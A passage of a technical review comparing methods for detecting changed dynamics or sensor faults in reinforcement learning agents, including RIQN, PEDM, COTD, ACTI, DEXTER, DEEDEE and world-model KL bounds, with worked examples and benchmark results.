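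An input can also look normal when the dynamics have changed. If the yellow key stops opening the yellow door, the agent sees a closed door while holding a key, as it did in every training episode. Detectors that score single observations give this one a low score, and so do ensembles of value networks, because the state is familiar. The change shows only in the transition, when the agent uses the key and the door stays closed. Mittag and colleagues include a similar fault in their benchmark that replaces each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Each delayed observation is nominal, so a detector can find the fault only by comparing observations with earlier ones or with the agent's actions.

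Observations may reveal such a change later. An agent that keeps trying the key receives the same image for a hundred steps, which is an unusual sequence. A robot with a worn motor may drift into positions it never reached in training. By then the old policy has been acting in the changed environment for some time, so a halt based on observations alone comes later than one based on the first unexpected transition.

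The most difficult inputs are those that no sensor records. Sedlmeier and colleagues give the example of predicting how far cars travel in a given time without measuring their speed. If every car in the training data drove at the same speed, a faster one would cover an unexpected distance, and a model of transitions could detect that something had changed, though not what. If speeds had varied in the training data, the distances would already have looked random, and a somewhat faster car would not stand out.

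Sometimes an unrecorded input has no measurable effect until it is too late. Suppose a person steps behind a reversing robot that has only a forward camera. Until they collide, the robot's observations, transitions and rewards are the same as they would be in an empty room. No choice of score or threshold could detect the person before then, so the designers would have to add a rear sensor or have someone watch the robot.

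## Checking transitions against learned dynamics

A change such as a key no longer opening its door shows up only in the transition, so a detector has to know what normally follows an action. Transition detectors learn this by training a dynamics model, a network that predicts what will happen next, on nominal experience. Their novelty score measures how far the prediction is from what actually happens. They need no reward, so they work just as well when the only reward comes at the end of the task.

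### A fault behind normal readings

Suppose a warehouse cart measures only its own speed. At every step, friction removes 10% of the speed and the motor adds the push that the policy commands:

$$v_{t+1} = 0.9\,v_t + u_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the speed in metres per second and $u_t$ is the push. A push of 0.1 holds the cart at a speed of 1. Small bumps in the floor make the actual speed differ from the formula's prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

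Now oil spills on the floor, and friction removes only 2% of the speed. The next speed is 0.98 + 0.1 = 1.08. A model that has learned the formula predicts 1.00, so the error is 0.08, or four standard deviations. An error that large would occur by chance about once in 16,000 steps. A speed of 1.08 is not unusual in itself, since the cart often reached 2 in training.

If the policy uses earlier speeds to keep correcting its push, it soon brings the cart back to a speed of 1, now with a push of only 0.02. A detector that monitors only the speed can then no longer detect the fault. But for this push the model predicts a speed of 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92, so the error is still 0.08 at every step.

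A worn motor that delivers half the commanded push has a similar effect. The policy settles on a push of 0.2, and the model predicts a speed of 1.1 while the cart runs at 1, an error of −0.1. Friction that removes 20% of the speed would give the same numbers, so the error at one speed doesn't identify the cause. An operator could tell the two apart by starting the cart from rest, where friction has no effect in this formula but the worn motor still halves the push.

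A transition error appears only when the agent uses the part that has changed. The worn motor causes no error while the cart coasts, and failed brakes cause none until the agent brakes. The alarm therefore always comes after the first bad transition, which is too late if that transition destroys the machine.

### Forecasts from past observations

Danesh and Fern built a detector called RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), which predicts a range of possible next values for each sensor feature instead of a single value. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls, so 90% of outcomes lie below the 0.9 quantile. The network can predict any quantile of the next value, so choosing quantiles at random gives random samples of that value. Each feature has its own network, with a memory that summarises earlier observations. None of the networks receives the agent's actions.

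Because a single network may be wrong where it had little data, RIQN uses an ensemble of five. Each draws eight samples, and the score is the average distance between the 40 samples and the actual observation:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40} \lVert o_t - \hat{o}_t^{(i)} \rVert_1$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, $\hat{o}_t^{(i)}$ is a sample, and the double bars stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all features. A CUSUM test turns the scores into alarms.

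Danesh and Fern tested RIQN on seven simulated control tasks with four kinds of sensor fault and four changes in dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered bodies or motors. They left out changes that made the agent crash soon afterwards, since a crash is easy to detect. The remaining changes still hurt performance. In LunarLander, for example, altering the engines reduced the average return from 213.5 to 81.0.

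In six of the seven tasks, RIQN's AUROC was at least 0.979 for sensor faults but only 0.78 to 0.84 for changes in dynamics. In the seventh, a two-legged walking robot, it was higher for changes in dynamics. RIQN probably does worse on dynamics in the other six partly because it doesn't take the agent's actions as input. The simulated wind, for example, altered the agent's commands, and a model without those commands as input can't be used to check whether the machine carried them out.

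Recurrent memory and the ensemble both improved detection. In Acrobot, a task with a swinging two-part arm, the AUROC averaged over all faults was 0.890 with recurrent memory and 0.783 with a network that received a short window of observations instead. For the walking robot, using five models instead of one raised the average AUROC from 0.781 to 0.851.

The detector's average delays were between 2.6 and 7.3 steps, but it also raised the alarm on 7% to 17% of nominal steps. A detector that sounded at random on 10% of steps would have an average delay of about 10 steps, so the false alarms make these short delays much less impressive. Danesh and Fern call for false alarm rates that are orders of magnitude lower.

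### How far ahead to predict

A detector can also predict several steps ahead. For a 10-step forecast, RIQN samples the next observation, treats it as real, and repeats this until the tenth step. The detector can check this forecast only 10 steps later. Danesh and Fern therefore regard the prediction horizon as the minimum detection delay, and their measured delays grew by about the length of the horizon.

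Strictly, this minimum applies only to forecasts made after the change. The scoring formula compares each new reading with an earlier forecast, so the first altered reading could already differ detectably from a forecast made before the change, if that forecast is precise enough. Forecasts become less precise the further ahead they reach.

A longer horizon helps when a change builds up slowly. Suppose the cart also measures its position, and the sensor drifts by 1 mm per step. A one-step forecast starts from the last reading, which has already drifted, so only the newest millimetre adds to the error. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 5 mm per step, that is 0.2 standard deviations. Over 20 steps the drift adds up to 20 mm. Independent ordinary errors partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of about 22 mm, and the drift is 0.9 standard deviations.

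Adding up one-step scores with CUSUM doesn't have the same effect, because these scores measure the size of an error but not its direction. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations raises the average error size by only about 2%.

Danesh and Fern compared horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps. The longer horizons clearly improved detection of sensor drift but made it harder to detect a sensor that suddenly dropped to zero. For changes in dynamics, one step was slightly better. Averaged over all faults, the three horizons performed about equally well, so the choice depends on whether designers are more worried about gradual drift or sudden failure.

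### Scoring the closest prediction

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), which does take the agent's action into account. Each network in the ensemble receives the current state and action and predicts a probability distribution over the next state. The detector draws samples from all of the networks, and its score is the distance from the actual next state to the nearest sample:

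$$z_t = \min_i \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(i)} \rVert$$

Taking the smallest error instead of the average matters when an action has several normal outcomes. Suppose the cart crosses the edge of a carpet, and its next speed is equally likely to be 0.6, if a wheel catches, or 1.0, if it doesn't. Half of the samples then lie near 0.6 and half near 1.0. The average distance from the samples is 0.2 for a normal speed of 1.0 and also for a speed of 0.8, which never occurred in training, so the average can't distinguish the two. The smallest distance is about 0 for the normal speed and 0.2 for the new one.

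However, one misplaced sample can hide a novelty. In a state that was rare in training, the networks' predictions may differ and their samples may be widely spread, which makes it more likely that one lands near the actual outcome by chance. PEDM's score can therefore be low where its model is least accurate.

According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM tied with RIQN for the best result on Danesh and Fern's tasks. It outperformed RIQN and other detectors in nearly all of Haider and colleagues' new tests, which change the dynamics, for example by altering gravity or multiplying the velocities of the agent's body parts. This fits the idea that RIQN's main weakness is that it leaves out the action, although the two detectors also differ in how they score errors.

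### A claimed guarantee of detection

Prashant and colleagues call their detector COTD (CVAE-based OOD transition detector). Their definition of an OOD transition compares its probability in training and deployment, which wouldn't reveal transitions that were already very random in training. They wanted to include those as well, so they replaced the comparison with the condition

$$P\big(\mathbb{E}_{T_t}[s] \neq s_2\big) > \delta$$

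Here $T_t$ is the distribution of next states in training, $s_2$ is the state that actually follows, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. A transition is OOD if it probably doesn't lead to the state one would expect from training.

Taken literally, the condition is very broad. At the edge of the carpet, the expected speed is 0.8, which never occurs, so every crossing would count as OOD even in an unchanged environment. (For states that are categories rather than numbers, the most frequent next state replaces the average.)

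The detector measures the difference between the actual next state and its reconstruction by a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which uses the previous state as context. The reconstruction is usually accurate for pairs of states that were common in training. The CVAE doesn't receive the action, so the method assumes that the fixed policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Because the actual next state is one of its inputs, the CVAE may also reconstruct some novel states well, as any autoencoder may.

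Five such models with different starting weights each produce an error for every transition. To set the threshold, the designers run the agent in the training environment and collect the errors of all five models. For a tolerance of $\delta$ and $N$ collected errors, the threshold is the $\delta N$-th smallest error. The alarm sounds if all five errors for a new transition reach the threshold.

Prashant and colleagues claim that this guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$. The guarantee doesn't follow, because every calibration error comes from the training environment. Ranking those errors can control how often nominal transitions cross the threshold, but not how often novel ones do. For example, while the cart with the worn motor coasts, its transitions are identical to nominal ones, so any threshold that flagged 95% of them would also flag 95% of the coasting transitions in the nominal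 environment.

The published rule nearly does that. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 calibration errors, the threshold is the 50th smallest error, so about 95% of nominal errors lie above it. Requiring all five models to agree would reduce the false alarm rate to 77% per step if their errors were independent. According to the paper, a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate. A designer who wants to halt an agent would have to set the threshold near the largest calibration errors instead, as conformal methods usually do to limit false alarms.

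The scores themselves can still be useful, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in each of four tasks: 1,000 in the unchanged environment, 500 with random disturbances affecting the agent's actions, and 500 with new values for physical parameters such as gravity. The table gives the AUROC averaged over both kinds of change.

| Task | COTD | PEDM | DEXTER |
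|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

COTD came first in every task, though by only 0.015 in Ant. Its lead is larger in the paper's overall figures, but COTD's figure there also includes results on rarely visited states in an unchanged environment, which PEDM and DEXTER were not tested on. On random disturbances alone, DEXTER did better than COTD in three of the four tasks.

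### Predicting forwards and backwards

A large prediction error may mean that the environment has changed or that the transition is hard to predict. Mittag and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in their study of transition irreversibility. They took the idea from fluctuation theorems in physics, which compare the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards. A hard transition should be hard to predict in both directions, so subtracting one result from the other might cancel the difficulty and leave only the novelty.

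Their detector, ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility), works as follows:

1. A forward model predicts how the state will change, given the current state and the action. A reverse model receives the next state and the same action, and predicts the change back to the current state.
2. The spread of each model's errors on nominal data gives a likelihood for any new error. These likelihoods are $q_f$ for the forward model and $q_r$ for the reverse model.
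3. The detector subtracts one log-likelihood from the other:

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

4. It corrects the contrast using the nominal mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ for that timestep, then averages the last 20 results to get the novelty score:

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

The absolute value in step 4 is necessary because a fault can push the contrast either up or down. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, the absolute deviation had an AUROC of 0.922. The contrast itself scored 0.491 and the negated contrast scored 0.548, both close to chance.

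Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors in six environments: LunarLander, Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid and the simplified Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment and repeated the procedure for each one. To calculate AUROC, they compared each score after a fault with the score at the same step of an undisturbed twin episode. The table shows some of the average results.

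| Detector | AUROC | False alarms per step when detecting 95% of faulty steps | Delay in steps | Scoring time per transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 µs |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 | 1.7 µs |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 µs |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 µs |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 | 18,439 µs |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 µs |

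ACTI had the highest AUROC of all 15 detectors, and its lead was largest for weak faults. At the lowest severity, it scored 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM. The delays were measured at a threshold that allows false alarms on about 5% of nominal steps. A detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would take about 20 steps to raise one. That rate is far too high for a system that halts at the first alarm.

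### What the reverse model contributed

The result is weaker support for comparing the two directions than it seems, because Mittag and colleagues got similar results without the reverse model. Their ACTI-Forward variant keeps everything else, including the timestep correction and the 20-step average. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference well within what chance could produce. It also raised the alarm 2.2 steps sooner and had a slightly but significantly higher area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of how well scores separate faulty from nominal steps.

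These tests don't prove the two versions are equivalent, but they give no reason to train a second model, so Mittag and colleagues recommend ACTI-Forward over their original design. They suggest the timestep correction may already remove the shared difficulty that the subtraction was meant to cancel. The two models' errors may also be correlated, since both learn from the same transitions with the same action labels.

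In the cart example, the correlation is so strong that the subtraction also removes the evidence. A reverse model that has learned the formula estimates the previous speed as $(v_{t+1} - u_t)/0.9$. On the oily floor, with a speed of 1 and a push of 0.02, it estimates 1.089 instead of 1. The error of 0.089 is again four standard deviations, because bumps in the floor also cause larger errors in the reverse model's estimates. Both likelihoods fall by the same factor, so the contrast doesn't change. Real robots have many sensors and imperfect models, so the cancellation is incomplete. A version with only the reverse model also performed about as well as ACTI, which suggests that the two models mostly carry the same information.

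ACTI's advantage over older detectors must therefore come from elsewhere. The single forward model in the table also predicts the next state from the state and the action, yet its AUROC was 0.911, while ACTI-Forward reached about 0.960. The two differ mainly in how they process the prediction error. ACTI-Forward weighs it by the nominal spread, corrects it for the timestep and averages it over 20 steps. PEDM used a one-step error without averaging. ACTI led PEDM by 0.041, about as much as ACTI gained from averaging alone at medium severity, so PEDM might close much of the gap if its scores were processed the same way.

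The averaging lengthened ACTI's delay at medium severity from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The timestep correction shortened the delay by about 16 steps compared with a single correction for the whole episode, so the extra nominal episodes are well worth recording.

### Which faults the benchmark covers

The main results use the only four kinds of fault that qualified in all six environments: sensor noise, missing sensor readings, a shift in the range of the readings, and a stuck actuator. The testers applied the first three to recordings after the episode had ended, so only the stuck actuator changed what the agent did. The AUROC of 0.958 therefore mainly measures how well sensor faults were detected, even though dynamics models seem best suited to detecting changes in dynamics.

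Results were more mixed for other faults, each tested only in the environments where it qualified. When Mittag and colleagues enlarged every movement by a constant factor, ACTI scored 0.96 in Acrobot but 0.805 in LunarLander. When the factor grew gradually, ACTI scored 0.724 in LunarLander. Another fault weakened the effect of only one action. On this fault, ACTI scored 0.894 in Breakout, compared with 0.600 for PEDM. It scored only 0.630 in Acrobot, where no detector exceeded 0.645.

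The large difference in speed often matters little in practice. A robot that makes 100 decisions per second has 10,000 microseconds for each, so PEDM's 222 microseconds fit easily. Speed matters more on small onboard processors. The times come from processing complete recorded episodes, and a detector that receives one transition at a time may take longer.

### Statistics over a short window

One-step predictions can miss errors that are correlated over time. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, causes similar errors from one frame to the next, and each may be small enough to pass as ordinary noise. DEXTER (detection via extraction of time series representations), by Nasvytis and colleagues, examines the last ten observations together. For each sensor dimension, it calculates many statistics, including the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation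 forest then scores these statistics by counting how many random splits of the data it takes to separate a new example from the rest. Unusual examples tend to take fewer splits. The final score is the average over all dimensions.

To test DEXTER, Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents in an environment with independent noise, then made the noise correlated over time without changing its strength. In the simplest test, the observations consisted only of noise. DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 when each value depended on the previous one and 0.83 when it depended on the value two steps earlier. PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50, no better than chance. This makes sense because PEDM's samples cover the normal range of the noise, and every correlated value lies within it.

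PEDM was much better at detecting severe faults. When the testers added a large constant to the agent's actions in CartPole, PEDM with CUSUM took 1.1 steps on average to raise the alarm, and DEXTER with CUSUM took 52.8. But with a small constant, PEDM took 200 steps and DEXTER took 44. For all five standard faults in CartPole, DEXTER's AUROC was lower for the severe version than for the mild one, which is a drawback in a detector meant to stop a machine. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest that combining the two methods may work best.

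DEXTER is also slow. In the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, it needed between 4 and 117 milliseconds per transition, depending on the environment, so it couldn't always keep up with 100 decisions per second. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced the 794 statistics per dimension to two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones:

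$$k = c\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\right)$$

Here $x_w$ is the latest of the $w$ values in the window, and $c$ and $\sigma$ are constants that set the scale. Isolation forests again produce the score. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM.

DEEDEE performed surprisingly well for such a simple method. In 24 tests with correlated noise, its AUROC was higher than DEXTER's in 16, equal in one and lower in seven. Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why it detects correlated noise without measuring correlation, but the effect of correlation on averages may explain it. If independent noise has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of ten values has a standard deviation of 0.32, because highs and lows largely cancel. If each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, the highs and lows hardly cancel, and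 the standard deviation of the mean is 0.92. The mean of the window therefore often takes values that were rare in training, even though the individual readings do not.

DEEDEE beat DEXTER in only three of 20 comparisons on the standard faults used to test PEDM, and tied in five. Two of the losses are doubtful. For changes of body mass in Reacher, a robotic-arm task, the DEEDEE paper lists AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.88 for DEXTER, but DEXTER's own paper gives 0.71 and 0.73. The higher figures match DEXTER's results for the same fault in another task, so they may be a copying error. DEEDEE also has a scale $\sigma$ that designers must tune on extra episodes.

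### The cost of ignoring actions

Neither DEXTER nor DEEDEE uses the agent's actions. On the oily floor, once the policy has brought the cart back to a speed of 1, they receive only a window of ten normal speeds. RIQN has the same limitation. It can react while the speed is changing, but once the speed is steady, RIQN predicts it correctly and its error disappears.

Including the action raised ACTI's AUROC by only 0.010 over the version without actions, although it shortened the delay by about 6 steps. Mittag and colleagues attribute the small gain to their policies, which nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so a model could learn what follows from the state alone. Actions should matter more for policies that choose partly at random or that use memory, like the one that steers the cart, but the study didn't test this.

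DEXTER and DEEDEE also treat each sensor dimension separately, so they may miss a contradiction between two readings that are normal on their own. Nasvytis and colleagues list this as a problem for future work. However, using a window can reveal patterns that one-step models miss. For delayed observations in Breakout, DEXTER with CUSUM had the highest AUROC of all 15 detectors, 0.720 compared with 0.680 for ACTI.

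### Random environments

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chobanov, 2023) observed that earlier research had concentrated on noise-free environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. Detection is much easier there because a single wrong prediction proves that something has changed.

If the bumps in the cart's floor were four times as large, the error of 0.08 would be one standard deviation instead of four. Even the best test with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 steps would then need about 18 steps to detect it, instead of one or two. A better model wouldn't help, because the randomness comes from the environment.

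The delay is far longer if the altered transition is rare. Suppose the lock in the gridworld used to stick one time in ten and, after some wear, sticks three times in ten. A single failure does not show that the lock has changed. Each attempt provides about 0.15 nats of evidence, so a CUSUM that allows one false alarm per 1,000 attempts takes about 45 attempts to detect the change. If the agent tries the lock once per episode, the alarm comes after about 45 episodes, and the transition detector is no faster than a test of rewards. If the lock breaks completely, three failures in a row are strong evidence, because at the old failure rate they would occur only once in 1,000 times.

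### Unexplored and unfamiliar places

A dynamics model learns from the places the trained policy visits, which often lie along a few efficient routes. In the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, each detector learned from 30 episodes. The model may predict badly in rarely visited places and set off an alarm even though the environment hasn't changed. An ensemble of networks can help an operator interpret an alarm. If the networks disagree, they probably lack data about that place, but if they agree and are all wrong, the environment is more likely to have changed.

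Disagreement alone isn't a sufficient signal, because it doesn't depend on what happens next. In the same benchmark, a detector that used only disagreement had an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.911 for a single forward model that checked the outcome.

Designers can reduce alarms of this kind by also training the model on recordings of the agent acting at random in the nominal environment. The model then learns what happens in the corners, so the alarm would no longer sound there. But the policy doesn't learn how to behave in the corners from this training, and may still perform poorly in them.

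The same problem arises without any extra training if the agent ends up in an unfamiliar place with the same dynamics. Suppose a worker moves the cart into a neighbouring hall with an identical floor. Every push still changes the cart's speed as predicted, so a detector that checks only those predictions raises no alarm. But the policy has never operated in that hall and might steer the cart down a flight of stairs.

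To cover this case, Mittag and colleagues tested a detector that measures how unusual each combination of state and action is, regardless of what follows. Its AUROC was 0.862 alone and 0.957 when combined with ACTI, which was no better than ACTI alone and lengthened the delay by almost 5 steps. However, none of the four main faults was designed to move an agent into unfamiliar but predictable territory, so the experiment provides little evidence about carts that people can pick up and carry. Those carts should also have a detector for unfamiliar observations, and its input has to include something that differs between the two halls, such as a camera image or a position.

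## Signals from a world model's latent state

A dynamics model that predicts sensor readings directly is awkward to use with a camera, because an image has thousands of pixels and most of them don't matter to the task. A world model compresses each image into a much smaller internal description, the latent state, and makes its predictions there. Some agents already need such a model for training, so a detector can reuse it without training a second network or measuring reward.

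### How a Dreamer agent predicts

Dreamer is a family of learning algorithms that train the policy mostly on imagined experience generated by a world model. The detectors in this section use DreamerV2 and DreamerV3. Both work with the current image $x_t$, a history $h_t$ that summarises everything up to the previous step, and a latent state $z_t$ that describes the current situation. In DreamerV2's standard settings, the latent state has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, and the model gives a probability for every value.

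While the agent runs, each step goes as follows:

1. A recurrent network updates the history from the previous history, latent state and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. From the history alone, the model computes probabilities for the latent state, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$. This is the prediction, which researchers call the prior.
3. The image arrives, and the model computes the probabilities again with the image included, $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. This is the estimate, or posterior.
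4. The policy chooses an action from the history and a latent state drawn from the estimate.

Training pulls the prediction and the estimate towards each other. A model could achieve this alone by giving every image the same useless estimate, so it is also trained to reconstruct the image and predict the reward from the latent state. DreamerV2 also puts 80% of the weight on improving the prediction and 20% on making the estimate easier to predict.

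Suppose the agent in the gridworld turns the key in the lock. The history contains the key, the closed door and the action, so the model predicts that the door will very likely be open. If the lock has changed, the image still shows a closed door, and the estimate contradicts the prediction.

The KL divergence from the prediction to the estimate measures the contradiction:

$$\text{surprise}_t = \sum_z p(z \mid h_t, x_t)\,\log\frac{p(z \mid h_t, x_t)}{p(z \mid h_t)}$$

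Bayesian surprise, which Itti and Baldi proposed in 2005, measures how much a new image changes the model's estimate of the latent state from its prediction. It is zero if the image changes nothing, and very large if the estimate gives a high probability to a state the prediction had almost ruled out. Because the prediction takes the agent's action into account, surprise can reveal a failed action even if the image is familiar. Using surprise to halt the agent still requires a threshold, and the size of ordinary surprises varies between tasks and within a task.

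### Deriving the KL bound

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models*, proposed a threshold that the model recomputes at every step. Their 2025 paper tested a revised version on more tasks. The method compares the surprise with how much information the image would give the model if it had no history. To measure this, they replace the history with a vector of zeros, written $h_0$, and run the same networks again. This gives four distributions over the latent state. The table shows them for a latent state with one variable and two possible values, "door open" and "door closed".

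| Distribution | Inputs | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, $p(z \mid h_t, x_t)$ | History and image | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Prediction, $p(z \mid h_t)$ | History | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Blank history, $p(z \mid h_0)$ | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blank history with image, $p(z \mid h_0, x_t)$ | Image | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The estimate uses the most information, so it serves as the standard for the others. The derivation starts with cross-entropy, which measures how badly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. Let $H(q, p)$ be the cross-entropy when the outcomes come from $q$ and the forecast is $p$. With $q$ as the estimate, the benefit of adding the image to a blank history is

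$$H\big(q,\ p(z \mid h_0)\big) - H\big(q,\ p(z \mid h_0, x_t)\big)$$

Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ plus the entropy of $q$, which doesn't depend on the forecast. The entropy cancels in the subtraction, leaving a difference of two KL divergences. A well-trained model should have little surprise left, so Zollicoffer and colleagues require the surprise to stay below this difference:

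$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q \,\|\, p(z \mid h_t)\big] \le \mathrm{KL}\big[q \,\|\, p(z \mid h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q \,\|\, p(z \mid h_0, x_t)\big]$$

The term on the left is the surprise, which measures the effect of removing the image. On the right, the first term measures the effect of removing both the image and the history, and the second measures the effect of removing only the history. Moving the second term to the left shows that the rule requires the separate effects of removing the image and removing the history to add up to no more than the effect of removing both.

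For the values in the table, the surprise is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.85} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.15} = 0.011$$

The right side is 0.368 − 0.037 = 0.331. The surprise is far below the bound, so there is no alarm.

Suppose the lock has changed and the image shows a closed door. The estimate becomes 0.1 for open and 0.9 for closed, the prediction stays the same, and the surprise rises to 1.40. The right side can't exceed 0.368, because that is the value with neither input and the formula only subtracts from it. The alarm therefore sounds regardless of the value for the blank history with the image.

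The bound also fails whenever its right side is negative, because a KL divergence cannot be below zero. The alarm then sounds even if the surprise is zero. The right side is negative when the image alone is a worse guide to the estimate than no information at all. An unfamiliar image can cause this by pushing the image-only distribution towards a situation that the history rules out.

### Violations without a novelty

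The paper's theoretical argument for the bound assumes that training has reduced the surprise to exactly zero and that the model matches the true distribution. The bound then holds if the right side isn't negative. According to the appendix, this is not a strict guarantee, partly because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The divergence from one distribution to another can exceed the sum of the divergences from the first to a third and from the third to the second, so the terms in the rule need not add up as the intuition suggests.

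The alarm can sound even when the environment hasn't changed. Suppose a left and a right corridor look alike, and the agent is in the left one 20% of the time when it sees this view. With a blank history, the model gives each corridor a probability of 0.5 before seeing the image, then 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right after seeing it. The agent correctly remembers turning left, so its prediction before the image and its estimate after it both give 0.95 for left. The surprise is therefore zero, but the right-hand side of the inequality is −0.85, so the alarm sounds. This happens because the image, without the memory, favors the wrong corridor.

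Ordinary randomness causes a different failure. The lock sticks one time in ten even when it is working normally, so the best possible prediction gives a probability of 0.9 to open. When the lock sticks, the estimate gives about 0.99 to closed, and the surprise is 2.22, above the bound of 0.63. A perfect model would therefore violate the bound on a tenth of attempts.

A real latent state has many variables, and their KL divergences add up. Each well-predicted variable like the one in the table adds 0.32 of slack between the two sides of the bound. Five such variables are enough to cancel the excess from the stuck lock and remove the false alarm. But if the lock breaks permanently, every failed attempt produces the same numbers, so the slack also prevents a correct alarm. Whether the bound works depends on how much of the latent state a novelty disturbs, and that has to be measured by experiment.

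In the nominal environment, the right side of the inequality was higher on average than the left in every Atari game that Zollicoffer and colleagues examined. That is encouraging, but the order could still have reversed at individual steps, and a single reversal would stop a system that halts at the first alarm.

### Comparing two decoded images

Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a detector called PP-Mare (post-prior mean absolute reconstruction error). The world model decodes the prediction into one picture and the estimate into another. The score is the average absolute difference between their pixels, and the detector raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. For the broken lock, the first picture shows an open door and the second a closed one. Unlike a KL divergence, the two pictures let an operator see at once what went wrong.

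Comparing the predicted picture with the estimated one works better than the ordinary autoencoder method of comparing the camera image with its reconstruction. In the earlier experiments, ordinary reconstruction error couldn't detect changes in dynamics at all. This is unsurprising, since an image such as a closed door is familiar even when the dynamics have changed. For a change that added lava, nominal and novel errors overlapped so much that apparently no threshold would have separated them.

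PP-Mare's weakness is that it averages over the whole picture. In a picture of six cells by six, a change in one cell contributes only 1/36 of what it would if it filled the picture. A missing key then adds less to the average than a slight error in the colour of the floor. PP-Mare also requires a choice of $\epsilon$, which Zollicoffer and colleagues set to 1 in the earlier experiments because they assumed no information about future novelties.

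### Results in MiniGrid

In every domain, Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent in the nominal environment, fixed its policy, and ran it for 50,000 steps in each changed environment. They compared the KL bound and PP-Mare with RIQN, Danesh and Fern's detector, which forecasts sensor features from earlier observations.

Six of the MiniGrid changes altered DoorKey, the task with the locked door. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only MiniGrid, gives these AUROCs:

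| Change | KL surprise | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key no longer opens the door | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.92 |
| Movement commands have the opposite effect | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.89 |
| The agent is moved to a random cell before it acts | 0.992 | 0.959 | 0.95 |
| The agent can't pick up the key | 0.78 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Lava appears around the goal | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.76 |
| Empty space replaces the door | 0.940 | 0.685 | 0.60 |

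In two other tests with changed appearance, Empty and Fetch, the KL surprise had AUROCs of 0.811 and 1, compared with 0.71 and 0.50 for RIQN. The surprise had the highest AUROC in six of the eight tests. One exception was Lava, the most dangerous change in the list, where it did worst of the three methods. The other was the test in which the agent couldn't pick up the key, where RIQN separated the steps perfectly and PP-Mare did worse than chance.

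These AUROCs evaluate only the left side of the bound, the surprise, because AUROC needs a single score. They don't test whether the right side is a good threshold. The same version of the paper also reports the percentage of steps after the first sign of novelty that each detector flagged. When empty space replaced the door, the surprise had an AUROC of 0.940, but the bound flagged only 13.6% of those steps. For lava, the bound flagged 62% and PP-Mare flagged 91%.

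The recurrent history probably explains part of this. Once the agent has seen the gap where the door used to be, its history contains the gap, and the next prediction includes it. The surprise then falls back below the bound, although the environment is still different. This does little harm if the system halts at the first alarm, but it would be a serious problem for a CUSUM test, which needs the deviation to persist.

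The first alarm matters most for halting, and the bound did well on this measure. In MiniGrid, the bound and PP-Mare both had average delay errors below one step, while RIQN's ranged from 0 to 6 steps. RIQN was quicker only in the lava test, and Zollicoffer and colleagues add that this comparison ignores its many misses there, so the averages apparently leave out changes that a detector failed to catch.

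The delay error is the absolute difference between the step at which the novelty can first be observed and the step of the alarm. An alarm five steps early therefore counts the same as one five steps late, even though the early alarm is false because nothing unusual has happened yet. In most of these tests, the count sensibly started when the novelty became observable, for example when the agent first tried the broken door or when the lava came into view.

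The comparison was slightly unfair to RIQN, which used a recommended CUSUM threshold of 1 without tuning. The paper acknowledges that this hurt RIQN's results. RIQN's lower AUROCs are therefore better evidence against it than its delays or false alarms, which depend on the threshold. RIQN's precision and recall for the broken lock also match those for the reversed movements to at least four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

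### Atari and simulated robots

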